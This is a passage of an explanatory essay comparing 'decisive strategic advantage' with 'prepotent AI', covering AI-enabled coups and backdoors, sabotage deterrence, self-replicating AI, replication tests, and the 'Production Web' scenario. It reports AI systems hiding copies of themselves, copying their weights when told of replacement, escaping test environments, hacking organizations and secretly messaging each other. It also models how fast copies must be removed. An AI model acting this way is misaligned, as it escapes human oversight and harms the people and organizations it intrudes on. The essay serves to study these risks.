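An AI that rules the world and is using up the world's resources has a decisive strategic advantage and is prepotent, but it may have crossed the two thresholds at different times.

An AI could become prepotent before it is strong enough to dominate the world. For example, it might hide copies of itself where people can't reach them and then spend two years preparing a takeover that is bound to succeed. People would lose the ability to stop the transformation once the copies were safe, two years before the AI could dominate the world. The order could also be reversed if whoever moves first wins. An AI might be able to defeat everyone with a surprise attack while people could still unplug it if they all decided to. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage without yet being prepotent.

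An AI can also be prepotent without dominating the world if other AIs rival it. To dominate the world, it has to be stronger than everyone, including other AIs, whereas to be prepotent it only has to be too powerful for humans to stop. Two AIs that nobody controls could be evenly matched for centuries while humans were unable to stop either.

### A government or company takes over with AI it controls

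Suppose a government uses AI to disarm and rule every other country, and its leaders can still switch the AI off. The leaders have a decisive strategic advantage. Even if their AI has changed the planet enormously, it isn't prepotent as long as switching it off would stop the change.

The billions of people under this government can't reach the off switch, so it doesn't help them. But the unstoppability condition depends on what people could do if everyone agreed, and "everyone" includes the dictator. The AI therefore counts as stoppable, because the dictator could agree to stop it. This definition fits the purpose of ARCHES, which is about extinction, but a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, even if the AI behind it was not prepotent.

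An AI that one person controls could also suddenly become prepotent. If a dictator has the only password and dies without passing it on, the AI may keep enforcing his orders with nobody able to revoke them.

#### How large a lead would be enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares such a lead to the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

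This example shows that a technological lead can win a war with few losses, but it falls far short of world domination. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition left its government in power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a decisive military advantage would require an extremely fast leap in military power, since with gradual progress other states could start their own projects and keep up. The leap would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, which works because a country that has been attacked can still strike back.

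Govind Pimpale argues in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that deterrence works only if the victim's leaders are able and willing to retaliate, some of their weapons survive the first strike, and the retaliation harms something the attacker cares about. Anyone trying to take over the world would have to eliminate at least one of these conditions. AI that could find every missile submarine might do this, as might an effective missile defense.

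#### Coups

The government that paid for the AI may not end up controlling it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to overthrow the existing political or military authorities. It gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden way into the system, which an engineer or a hacker might install. Officials could believe they commanded the AI until it began taking orders from someone else.

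Pimpale therefore asks how long a person would need to control the AI to win, a period he calls the breakout time. If a few hours were enough, a single rogue employee might manage it. If it took several days, the plotters would probably need soldiers to hold the building. Some weapons would also work only while they were secret. A company with a hidden swarm of drones, for example, would lose its advantage once the state found out.

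According to Katzke and Futerman, even a project with no traitors would endanger a democracy. An AI powerful enough to overwhelm foreign armies would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home. A race increases the danger because the project has to move quickly and in secret, without public input.

None of these coups involves prepotent AI as long as the plotters can switch the AI off. That seems right if the question is only about the machine, but it also means that a government that tested the AI for prepotence would not learn whether its own engineers were about to overthrow it.

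Who is in control can also be less clear than the plotters think. In a scenario from Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Google starts following an AI's advice on strategy and product launches. The advice makes the company more powerful, while code the AI writes quietly sabotages other people's AI projects, and Google becomes the dominant world power. Its executives could presumably still turn the AI off, in which case it is not prepotent. But because the AI is making the choices, it is hard to say whether the company or the AI has the decisive strategic advantage.

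#### Racing for dominance

A state that tries to dominate the world with AI could end up with an AI it doesn't control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", which assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence can keep control of it, and an "extinction doctrine", which predicts that they can't. Both expect the AI to be strong enough to overpower everyone else. In effect, they agree that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage but disagree about whether it would be prepotent.

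Katzke and Futerman think the argument for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. It assumes that a superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces. If so, a state that lost control of one would be in as much danger as its enemies. The rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would also make the system harder to control, and fear of falling behind would encourage the state to go ahead before its safeguards were ready.

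Hendrycks and colleagues compare the risks of an AI race to those of the first atomic bomb test. Some of the scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control, because losing to a rival would seem just as bad.

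#### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state came close to a monopoly on superintelligence, rival powers would sabotage its project. They would do so whether or not they expected the state to keep control of its AI, because either outcome would threaten their survival. Knowing this, each state would hold back from seeking a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

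The sabotage could begin with spying, followed by covert interference, such as hackers spoiling a training run so that the AI performs badly. If that failed, rivals could openly attack a data center's cooling system or power supply. The next steps would be missile strikes and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the order of these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centers far from cities.

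The proposal assumes that the leading project is visible and easy to damage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already true, because nobody can defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. A state could bury its computers, but construction might take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in. They conclude that MAIM is already the default between the major powers.

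MAIM also assumes that people can still stop the AI. If the AI has already spread beyond the building that housed it, bombing that building may achieve nothing. Sabotage can keep a project from producing prepotent AI, but it can't be relied on afterward, so saboteurs have to act before the danger is obvious. They may then attack a harmless project, or wait too long because they expect to get another chance.

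Katzke and Futerman agree with much of this account but see more danger in the situation. A rival might wrongly judge that it could destroy the leader's data centers in a limited attack without starting a nuclear war. They would rather have states agree not to race at all. They describe the situation as a "trust dilemma", in which both sides would rather hold back and each races only if it expects the other to. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does.

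If that is right, states need a way to monitor each other more than they need threats. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt as unrealistic because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and compliance can't be verified. But they also recommend inspections to make sabotage less likely, so the two proposals are closer than they first appear. Inspections might fail, however, if the crucial advance is an idea that a small team can use on modest hardware.

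### An attack that leaves nobody in charge

An AI might also destroy humanity without ever having the means to dominate the world, and so without a decisive strategic advantage. For example, it might release several engineered diseases and shut down the world's power grids. Everyone would die, and the AI would stop working a few weeks later because nobody would be left to run the power stations.

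Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that for this kind of reason it may be unwise to focus only on decisive strategic advantage. He proposes a weaker threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which an AI has once its technology and other strengths are enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more, about one in every 800 alive today.

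An AI could reach this level with only a few of the abilities that Bostrom's superintelligence has. Sotala calls biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation "crucial capabilities". How good the AI would have to be at these depends on other people's defenses. It might not have to be very intelligent, since a person with the authority to launch a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

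Bostrom's argument suggests that an AI should wait to attack until it is strong enough to win, because a failed attack would probably end with people shutting it down. Sotala replies that an AI with rivals may lose its chance by waiting. Suppose an attack today has a 5 percent chance of success, and an attack next year would have a 60 percent chance, but only if no other AI has struck first. If there is a 95 percent chance that one will, waiting gives the AI only a 3 percent chance overall (0.6 × 0.05), so an AI that cared only about winning would attack today, even though it would very likely fail.

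Many AIs could reason this way at once. In another of Sotala's scenarios, a series of AI systems get out of control, and each does enormous damage before people contain it. Even if humanity survives, damaged governments may find it harder to cooperate and plan ahead, which would make the next AI disaster harder to survive.

An AI can also attack without any such calculation, if somebody tells it to. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose user told it to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but a much more capable agent with the same instructions might follow them regardless of whether it would survive.

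The AI that kills everyone by spreading diseases is unsurvivable. If extinction counts as a large enough impact, the AI is also prepotent, because no group of people can stop the diseases once they are spreading. This is true even though the AI stops working soon afterward, since the diseases would keep spreading without it.

However, major strategic advantage is a poor substitute for prepotence. An AI that killed 20 million people before the survivors shut it down and rebuilt would have had a major strategic advantage, but it would not have been prepotent. Sotala's threshold suits people who want to prevent catastrophes of every size, but it is far too broad for identifying the point at which humanity can no longer recover.

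### An AI that could dominate but accepts shutdown

An AI that could easily take over the world, but that accepts only the order to shut down and always obeys it, would have a decisive strategic advantage, because Bostrom's definition requires only the means to dominate. It would not be prepotent, because people could stop it. If it followed other orders too, the advantage would arguably belong to whoever gave them, and this would be another case of people ruling with AI they controlled.

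States have held back in a similar way. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, treats America's early monopoly on nuclear weapons as a decisive strategic advantage that the country chose not to use. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had its own bomb. Pimpale notes that several senior military figures also favored a preventive war, and that Eisenhower was appalled by the number of people it would kill.

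It is unclear whether the United States could have won. A commenter in Grace's reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it. If people still disagree about who could have dominated the world in 1947, they will probably find it very hard to tell whether a new AI could do so.

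Pimpale thinks the definition of a decisive strategic advantage should include willingness, because an ability that an actor would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts as one. His example is a disease that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a chosen few, which terrorists might be willing to release but a democracy would not. He redefines the term as having both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own.

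Under this definition, the AI that always accepts shutdown would have no decisive strategic advantage. The change makes forecasts more realistic but makes the concept less useful as a warning, because willingness can change much faster than ability, for example after an election or a software update. An actor that could take control is therefore a reason to worry even while it is friendly.

It is similarly hard to tell whether the AI is prepotent in this case, because people would have to know whether it will keep accepting shutdown when a great deal depends on it. Bostrom describes an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi and which cooperates with people because that helps it calculate. If it ever expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behavior would change at once. Until then, it would be hard to distinguish from an AI that would always accept shutdown. Critch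 and Krueger wanted a threshold that did not rely on treating AI as an agent with goals, but the goals of an AI this powerful could determine whether it crosses their threshold.

### How the two thresholds are related

The four cases come out as follows.

| Case | Who has a decisive strategic advantage? | Is the AI prepotent? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takes over and uses up the Earth's resources | The AI | Yes |
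| A government or company rules with AI it can switch off | The government or company | No |
| An AI that could never rule the world destroys humanity and itself | Nobody | Yes, if extinction counts as a large enough impact |
| An AI could take over but accepts shutdown | The AI, on Bostrom's definition | No |

A decisive strategic advantage and prepotent AI can each exist without the other. A ruler who controls the world with AI that can still be switched off has the advantage without prepotent AI. An AI that causes human extinction and is destroyed in the process is prepotent but does not have the advantage. If extinction doesn't count as transforming the Earth, the second example could instead be many unstoppable systems that transform the planet without any one of them dominating the others.

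This happens because a decisive strategic advantage is a power that an actor holds, while prepotence is about what would happen if someone deployed a technology. An actor may hold the advantage without ever using it. A technology can be prepotent even if nobody would gain power from deploying it, and someone with little power of their own may be able to deploy it.

### The case for keeping decisive strategic advantage

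A government choosing among these thresholds might reasonably prefer decisive strategic advantage, because it involves a particular actor that officials can look for. They can ask which projects have the most computing power, who directs them and how far behind their competitors are. Bostrom thought that authorities could easily monitor very large projects, though a small one that was secret from the start might escape notice. Prepotence could come from any combination of systems anywhere, so inspectors would have no particular site to check.

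The older concept also explains why someone would create the danger. A state may race to build AI because it wants to rule or because it fears being ruled, and other states can respond to either motive with threats or reassurance. The definition of prepotence includes no such motive, so it gives other states no basis for negotiation.

It also suggests acting before the leader gets too far ahead. Inspections, sabotage and proposals to slow everyone down are all meant for that period. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). Its researchers thought a delay would give the world time to prepare, though they did not think people could prevent superintelligence altogether.

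These are strong reasons to keep the concept for studying arms races, coups and tyranny, but weaker reasons to make it the main threshold for extinction, because they all depend on there being a single leader. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe companies and armed forces that hand decisions over to AI because their competitors are doing so, until they can't function without it. Mutual sabotage would do little to prevent this, because it is meant to keep the great powers roughly level, and rivals that are roughly level have the most reason to worry about falling behind.

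## Software that copies itself faster than people can remove it

A group of AI programs could become unstoppable even if people could easily delete any one of them. To stop programs that copy themselves, people have to delete copies faster than new ones appear, which is impossible if the copying is fast enough.

Critch and Krueger call this route to prepotence "replication speed" and compare it to a virus that destroys a large animal. The virus takes cells apart for material to build more viruses, and the animal dies as a side effect. The virus can do this without being more intelligent than the animal, because it only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system, which is a single, narrow problem.

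The comparison shows that something simple can kill something complicated just by multiplying, but not that this is likely, since animals survive most infections. They survive partly because immune cells also multiply once they recognize a virus, so the defense grows along with the attack.

Critch told the Future of Life Institute that this route seemed less plausible to him than technological autonomy, though he had no strong position. He said it might depend on nanotechnology, and on whether anyone could build machines that cover the Earth so fast that people suffocate on them or their exhaust.

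Critch's machines would transform the Earth simply by multiplying, because each new one uses up some of the planet. Software, by contrast, copies itself onto computers that people have already built, so it can spread much faster but does much less damage by spreading. A self-copying program might therefore meet the unstoppability condition while falling far short of the impact condition.

### A model of growth and removal

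Suppose there are *N*<sub>0</sub> copies of a program to begin with. Each copy makes new ones at an average rate of *r* a day, and people remove a fraction *d* of all copies each day. After *t* days the number of copies is

*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub> · exp((*r* − *d*)*t*).

The number of copies grows if *r* is larger than *d* and shrinks if *r* is smaller. If the copies would double every 10 days without removal, *r* is about 0.069 per day. The table shows the effect of different removal rates at that value of *r*.

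| Copies removed each day | Average life of a copy | New copies each one makes | What happens to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 days | 3.5 | Doubles about every 14 days |
| 5% | 20 days | 1.4 | Doubles about every 36 days |
| 6.9% | 14 days | 1 | Stays the same |
| 10% | 10 days | 0.7 | Halves about every 23 days |

The third column is *r*/*d*, the same kind of ratio that epidemiologists use to tell whether a disease will spread. People can stop the software without catching every copy at once, as long as they find and delete copies quickly enough that the average copy lasts less than two weeks.

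In this model, a program is unstoppable if its copying rate, *r*, would stay above the removal rate, *d*, even if humanity united to lower *r* and raise *d* as far as it could. People could lower *r*, for example, by cutting the connections that copies travel along.

Even if people remove copies faster than the program makes them, removing them all could take a long time. If there are a million copies and the number halves every 23 days, people will need about 15 months to get down to the last one, and the program can do a lot of harm in the meantime.

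The model also assumes that people can always remove the same percentage of copies. It might be more realistic to assume that they can clean a fixed number of machines a day. If that number is 1,000 and *r* is 0.069, the number of copies falls as long as there are fewer than about 14,400 and grows once there are more. The program could therefore become unstoppable without any change to its code. If it also met the impact condition, this would be a deployment event. But a united humanity would train more people and write software to clean machines faster, which would raise the threshold.

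#### Limits on hardware and money

No program can keep doubling forever, because it runs out of computers. If *K* machines are suitable and copying slows down as they fill up, the number of copies levels off at *K*(1 − *d*/*r*), where *r* is the initial copying rate and *d* is the removal rate. With a doubling time of 10 days and 5 percent of copies removed a day, the program would end up on about 28 percent of the suitable machines and stay there. People would do better if they also repaired the weakness that let the program in, because each repaired machine lowers *K*.

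A program that rents computers instead of breaking into them has to earn money. Suppose each copy earns $5 a day more than it spends, and a new copy costs $500 to set up. Each copy can then pay for another every 100 days, so *r* is 0.01 and the number of copies doubles about every 69 days. Removing just over 1 percent of copies a day would make that number shrink, and people could also refuse to do business with the program.

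#### Switching everything off

If everyone on Earth agreed, they could switch off every computer within reach, and *d* would be close to 100 percent for a day. But copies saved on disks could start running again when the machines did, so people would have to check each machine before restarting it, without most of the computers they normally work with. Whether they count as able to stop the program depends on how much damage they are allowed to do to themselves in the process, which the definition doesn't specify.

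Software that runs only on computers people control is hard to make unstoppable. It would need machines and power supplies that people can't reach, or need to spread through systems that people can't survive without.

### Tests of self-replication

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about *r*, which bears on one part of the unstoppability condition. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from 11 tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. The models were best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

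A model has to get through all of these stages in a row without anyone noticing. If there were four stages and a model had a 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. The institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

That conclusion may already be out of date. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can do by themselves. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been every eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

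Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security research lab, tested the whole sequence at once in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They instructed AI agents to break into another computer on a test network and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. OpenAI's models went from 0 percent with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its rate drops to 15 percent if refusals count as failures.

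The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. The installed model was therefore less capable than the agent that installed it. When Qwen models tried to copy themselves, they succeeded in up to 33 percent of runs.

An AI system that copies itself is harder to stop if each copy has its own model weights. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) studied thirty models from eight families. It excluded models that people can use only through a company's servers, because a "copy" of such a system would still depend on the original server, and the company could stop all the copies at once by closing the connection. As Air and colleagues write, people would have to disable every copy that has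 its own weights.

#### From success rates to growth rates

In one of the Palisade runs, an agent started on a computer in Canada and produced a chain of three copies, in the United States, Finland and India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

The chain shows what is possible, but it was not typical. When Air and colleagues tested a larger Qwen model one step at a time, it succeeded in 19 percent of runs at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps.

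But a copy that fails can try again. If each copy makes one attempt an hour and succeeds 6 percent of the time, it will make about 1.4 new copies a day, enough for the total to double every 12 hours. Even a low success rate would lead to very fast growth if there were plenty of machines as easy to break into as the ones in the test. The supply of such machines probably matters more than the success rate.

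Palisade also built a simulator that uses its test results and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, a simulated outbreak started by Opus reached 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes on average, so people would have to remove half of all copies every 53 minutes to keep the number from growing.

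Palisade's researchers call the result an upper limit, and the assumption of unlimited targets would fail within a day. After another 12 hours at the same pace, there would be about 170 million copies. The smaller Qwen models ran on one data-center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the largest needed two. The world almost certainly doesn't have enough of these processors for that many copies, and most home computers couldn't run even one copy.

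The targets were also easy, because each had a single known type of weakness and no further defenses, and the agents knew which machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results might look much less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. On a well-defended network, copies would find fewer machines to enter and would not last as long on them.

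#### Whether a model would try

Air and colleagues told their agents to copy themselves, so the results show what models can do but not whether they would do it unprompted. The UK institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after being told they would be replaced.

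*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put more than 20 AI agents under realistic working pressures and measured how often and how excessively they copied themselves. It found significant risks in many of them, and found that an agent's success rate at copying itself poorly predicted its risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly found that ability alone didn't determine the risk. Larger models within a family were more likely to replicate, but families differed. Several Qwen models had crossed the paper's early-warning threshold, while most of the others, including the Claude models, had not.

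These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model may never copy itself in ordinary use and still do so when given a heavy workload and control of the servers. For the unstoppability condition, the model's own tendencies may not matter much, because one person who wants to start an outbreak is enough. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said they were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about an AI going out of control on its own.

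### Could people shut down an AI that has spread worldwide?

Far fewer studies have looked at *d*. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the research organization RAND, examines three options the United States could use, alone and at short notice, against a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer finds none of them reliable.

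The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that hitting a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would protect much of the equipment inside them. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and strike back.

In the model, shutting down the internet would lower *r*, because copies could no longer travel easily, but it wouldn't delete any of them. It might also lower *d*, since people would have to organize the cleanup without the internet, so it might not help overall. A complete shutdown would also be very hard. Data can take many routes, including through more than a thousand exchange points where networks connect, and a capable AI might find routes that people had overlooked.

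The third option is to fight the AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would break into computers, modify themselves to survive there and use up computing power the AI could otherwise use, which would lower *K* in the model. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete copies of the rogue AI, which would raise *d*. It could run on whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could break into. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them. A hunter/killer AI strong enough to win might also be hard to control, and people would then face a second outbreak.

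Critch and Krueger's definition of an unstoppable AI assumes that everyone agrees to stop it, so none of this establishes that a dispersed AI would meet it. Universal agreement would remove two of the worst obstacles, because other nuclear powers would not retaliate against explosions they had approved, and foreign network operators would cooperate. The remaining obstacles would be technical, such as shielded equipment and an AI that finds new routes for its data. Vermeer also leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to data centers, which a united humanity could take everywhere at once. His findings are therefore better read as a low estimate of *d*.

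People who agree to act also need to be organized. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible so that they could shape an international response. If copies double every 10 days, there would be eight times as many to remove after a month spent on this question. Vermeer recommends planning and coordinating before a crisis, which would raise *d* when it matters most.

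### Agents that left their tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and entered other organizations' computers. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Anthropic then said that its models had hacked three organizations (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*). In early August, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute revealed more cases on the same day. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website.

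*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the UK institute's study, agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent.

These incidents are evidence about only parts of the unstoppability condition. The agents got into real organizations' systems, not just practice targets, which answers one objection to the Palisade tests. But breaking into a computer is only one step in self-replication. An agent that enters a company's network and leaves no working copy there adds nothing to *N*, so we can't estimate *r* from these incidents.

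They may be more informative about *d*, because people can't delete copies they haven't found. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* reports that several of OpenAI's agents left each other messages for months without anyone noticing. If people took 60 days, on average, to find each copy of a self-copying program, they could remove at most about 1.7 percent of the copies a day, even if they deleted each one immediately. That would be too slow to stop the spread of any program that doubles its copies in less than about six weeks.

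The agents worked inside one company's systems, so their messages are only a rough guide to how long a spreading program would stay hidden. An outbreak would probably attract attention sooner, because each new copy takes up an expensive processor that somebody else wants. A program could stay hidden longer by spreading slowly, but then people could stop it with a much lower *d*.

### Why software that is hard to delete may not be prepotent

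Malicious software that spreads by itself is already a routine problem. Some of it may never disappear completely, but it has not changed the Earth as much as farming and industry have. A self-copying AI that permanently occupied a quarter of the world's data-center processors and used them for pointless calculations would be a much bigger nuisance. It would make computing more expensive and might slow research and trade, but it would still fall far short of the impact condition.

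People might give up networked computers altogether to get rid of such a program. That would be a huge change, but it would mostly undo the last few decades of technology, which seems smaller than everything humanity has done to the planet.

To meet the impact condition, the copies would have to use the computers they occupied, perhaps to take control of factories and power stations or to do enough scientific research to build their own machines. The danger would then come from replication combined with another ability, such as technological autonomy. Replication would make that ability more dangerous, because one research program that people could easily switch off might become a million copies that they couldn't.

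The copies would also have to keep their hardware working. Processors fail, and software can't replace them without factories and machines to do the repairs. If the copies depended on people for new processors, a united humanity could refuse to make any and wait for the old ones to wear out. This might take years, but it would keep *d* above some minimum, however well the copies hid. Vermeer avoids the problem by assuming an AI that can survive without human maintenance, which current models can't do.

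A self-copying AI that met both conditions might not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, since the person who released the first copy might have no more control over the rest than anyone else. An inspector looking for a project about to dominate the world could miss this kind of AI, because its spread could start with one person, a model that anyone can download and one rented computer.

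## An automated economy that nobody owns

Companies run entirely by software could together become prepotent even if each had a lawful owner and no plan to take over anything. Each owner would have only one company, so nobody would own the economy that the companies formed, and nobody would have decided to build it.

Critch and Krueger describe a scenario in which machines gradually replace human workers until non-human entities do most of the world's trading and consuming. Many people would find that bleak, but it would threaten human survival only once autonomous companies, which need no human staff, outcompeted and replaced human institutions. Idealists might set up the first ones to make finance or manufacturing more open or efficient. Later ones might go into mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply the rest with raw materials. If some combination of these companies could sustain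 and expand an economy without humans, the companies would need nothing from people, and people could no longer influence them through trade.

Critch and Krueger write that this could amount to prepotence, but losing bargaining power is not enough by itself. A country that grows its own food and makes its own weapons can ignore a trade embargo, but an army might still defeat it. Similarly, people with nothing to sell to the machine economy might still be able to cut its power lines, and the unstoppability condition assumes that all of them would help.

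People may also keep their bargaining power for longer than it seems, because an economy in which machines did 99 percent of the work could still depend completely on one input that only people could supply. If automated companies could make everything except the machines that produce computer chips, for example, people could cut off their supply of hardware, as they could with self-copying software.

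Critch and Krueger expect that once the machine economy no longer depended on people, its waste and resource use would endanger them by default. The leading companies could prevent this by agreeing to provide something like welfare payments and environmental protection, but they would need a reason that didn't depend on what people produce. Because no single developer would be responsible for the whole economy, it might not get the safety work that a single dangerous machine would.

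### One or many people, one or many systems

Most research on catastrophic risks from AI before 2020 concerned one person and one AI system. Critch and Krueger distinguish four ways of delegating tasks to AI, and their name for each gives the number of people first, then the number of AI systems.

| Kind of delegation | Who delegates to what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One person or organization to one AI system | A lawyer has an AI draft a contract |
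| Single/multi | One person or organization to several AI systems | A company runs a fleet of delivery robots |
| Multi/single | Several people or organizations to one AI system | Several hospitals share a scheduling system |
| Multi/multi | Several people or organizations to several AI systems | Investors' programs trade on one stock market |

An organization counts as "single" if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person.

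According to the "multiplicity thesis", single/single delegation to a powerful AI soon creates incentives to involve more stakeholders and more AI systems. Outsiders want a share of control because so much depends on the system. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected it to work. They can also make money by selling copies, and other research groups that see what it can do have reasons to build their own.

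The thesis is about incentives, so it does not rule out a project that keeps its system to itself. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might prevent everyone else from copying its system, but only if it had a large lead and its owners stayed united. Any one of these pressures could be enough to produce a second owner or system.

It is uncertain how well the world would cope with many owners and many systems, and Critch and Krueger give examples on both sides. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned CFCs, in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Engineers agreed on the internet's basic protocols without a formal hierarchy. But competing trading programs contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and military leaders in the First World War had not worked out how to use the weapons of the previous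 century. The Montreal Protocol is a limited precedent, because industry could find substitutes for CFCs, while an automated economy that supplied most of what people use would be much harder to give up.

### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) turns the machine economy into a story called the "Production Web". Version 1a goes as follows.

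1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing firms use it to build management software, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work, including settling disputes among staff.
2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade with one another. New manufacturers use robots to build almost anything. Together, these companies form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it.
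4. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web replace all their human workers, who get generous retirement packages.
5. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can make a legal case that the companies are doing harm.
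6. People become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are everywhere, well defended and essential to people's basic needs, and nobody can stop them.
7. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and humanity dies.

People discover at step 6 that they can't stop the companies, but they may have lost the ability earlier. At step 3 the web no longer needs outside suppliers, but its companies still employ people, who could all go on strike. After step 4 a strike would achieve nothing, so a united humanity would have to use force, which might work until the factories had strong enough defenses. The web therefore probably meets the unstoppability condition between steps 4 and 6, though Critch doesn't say when the companies build their defenses.

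One obstacle at step 6, defenses that no army could overcome, would make the web unstoppable on any reading of the definition. The other, humanity's dependence on the factories, would do so only if being "able to stop" the web includes surviving without it.

It is harder to say when the web meets the impact condition. It could do so as soon as its growth was certain to transform the planet, even if people had noticed only cheaper goods. The deployment event would then have no launch date, because ordinary business software and factories already in use would together become prepotent without anyone recording when.

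#### What changes in versions 1b and 1c

In version 1b, automation starts with engineering. A coding assistant takes over the engineers' work, companies use it to write negotiating software, and a later product decides what to build next.

In version 1c, some banks keep up by automating. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose influence, and this version, like the other two, ends in human extinction.

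In Version 1c, some people also ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. The prospect of civil war doesn't show that the web is prepotent, because nobody would fight on the companies' side if everyone agreed to stop them. At this point the web is an example of what other researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people could still take back control together but don't. It becomes prepotent later, if the companies can win without human allies.

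### Robust agent-agnostic processes

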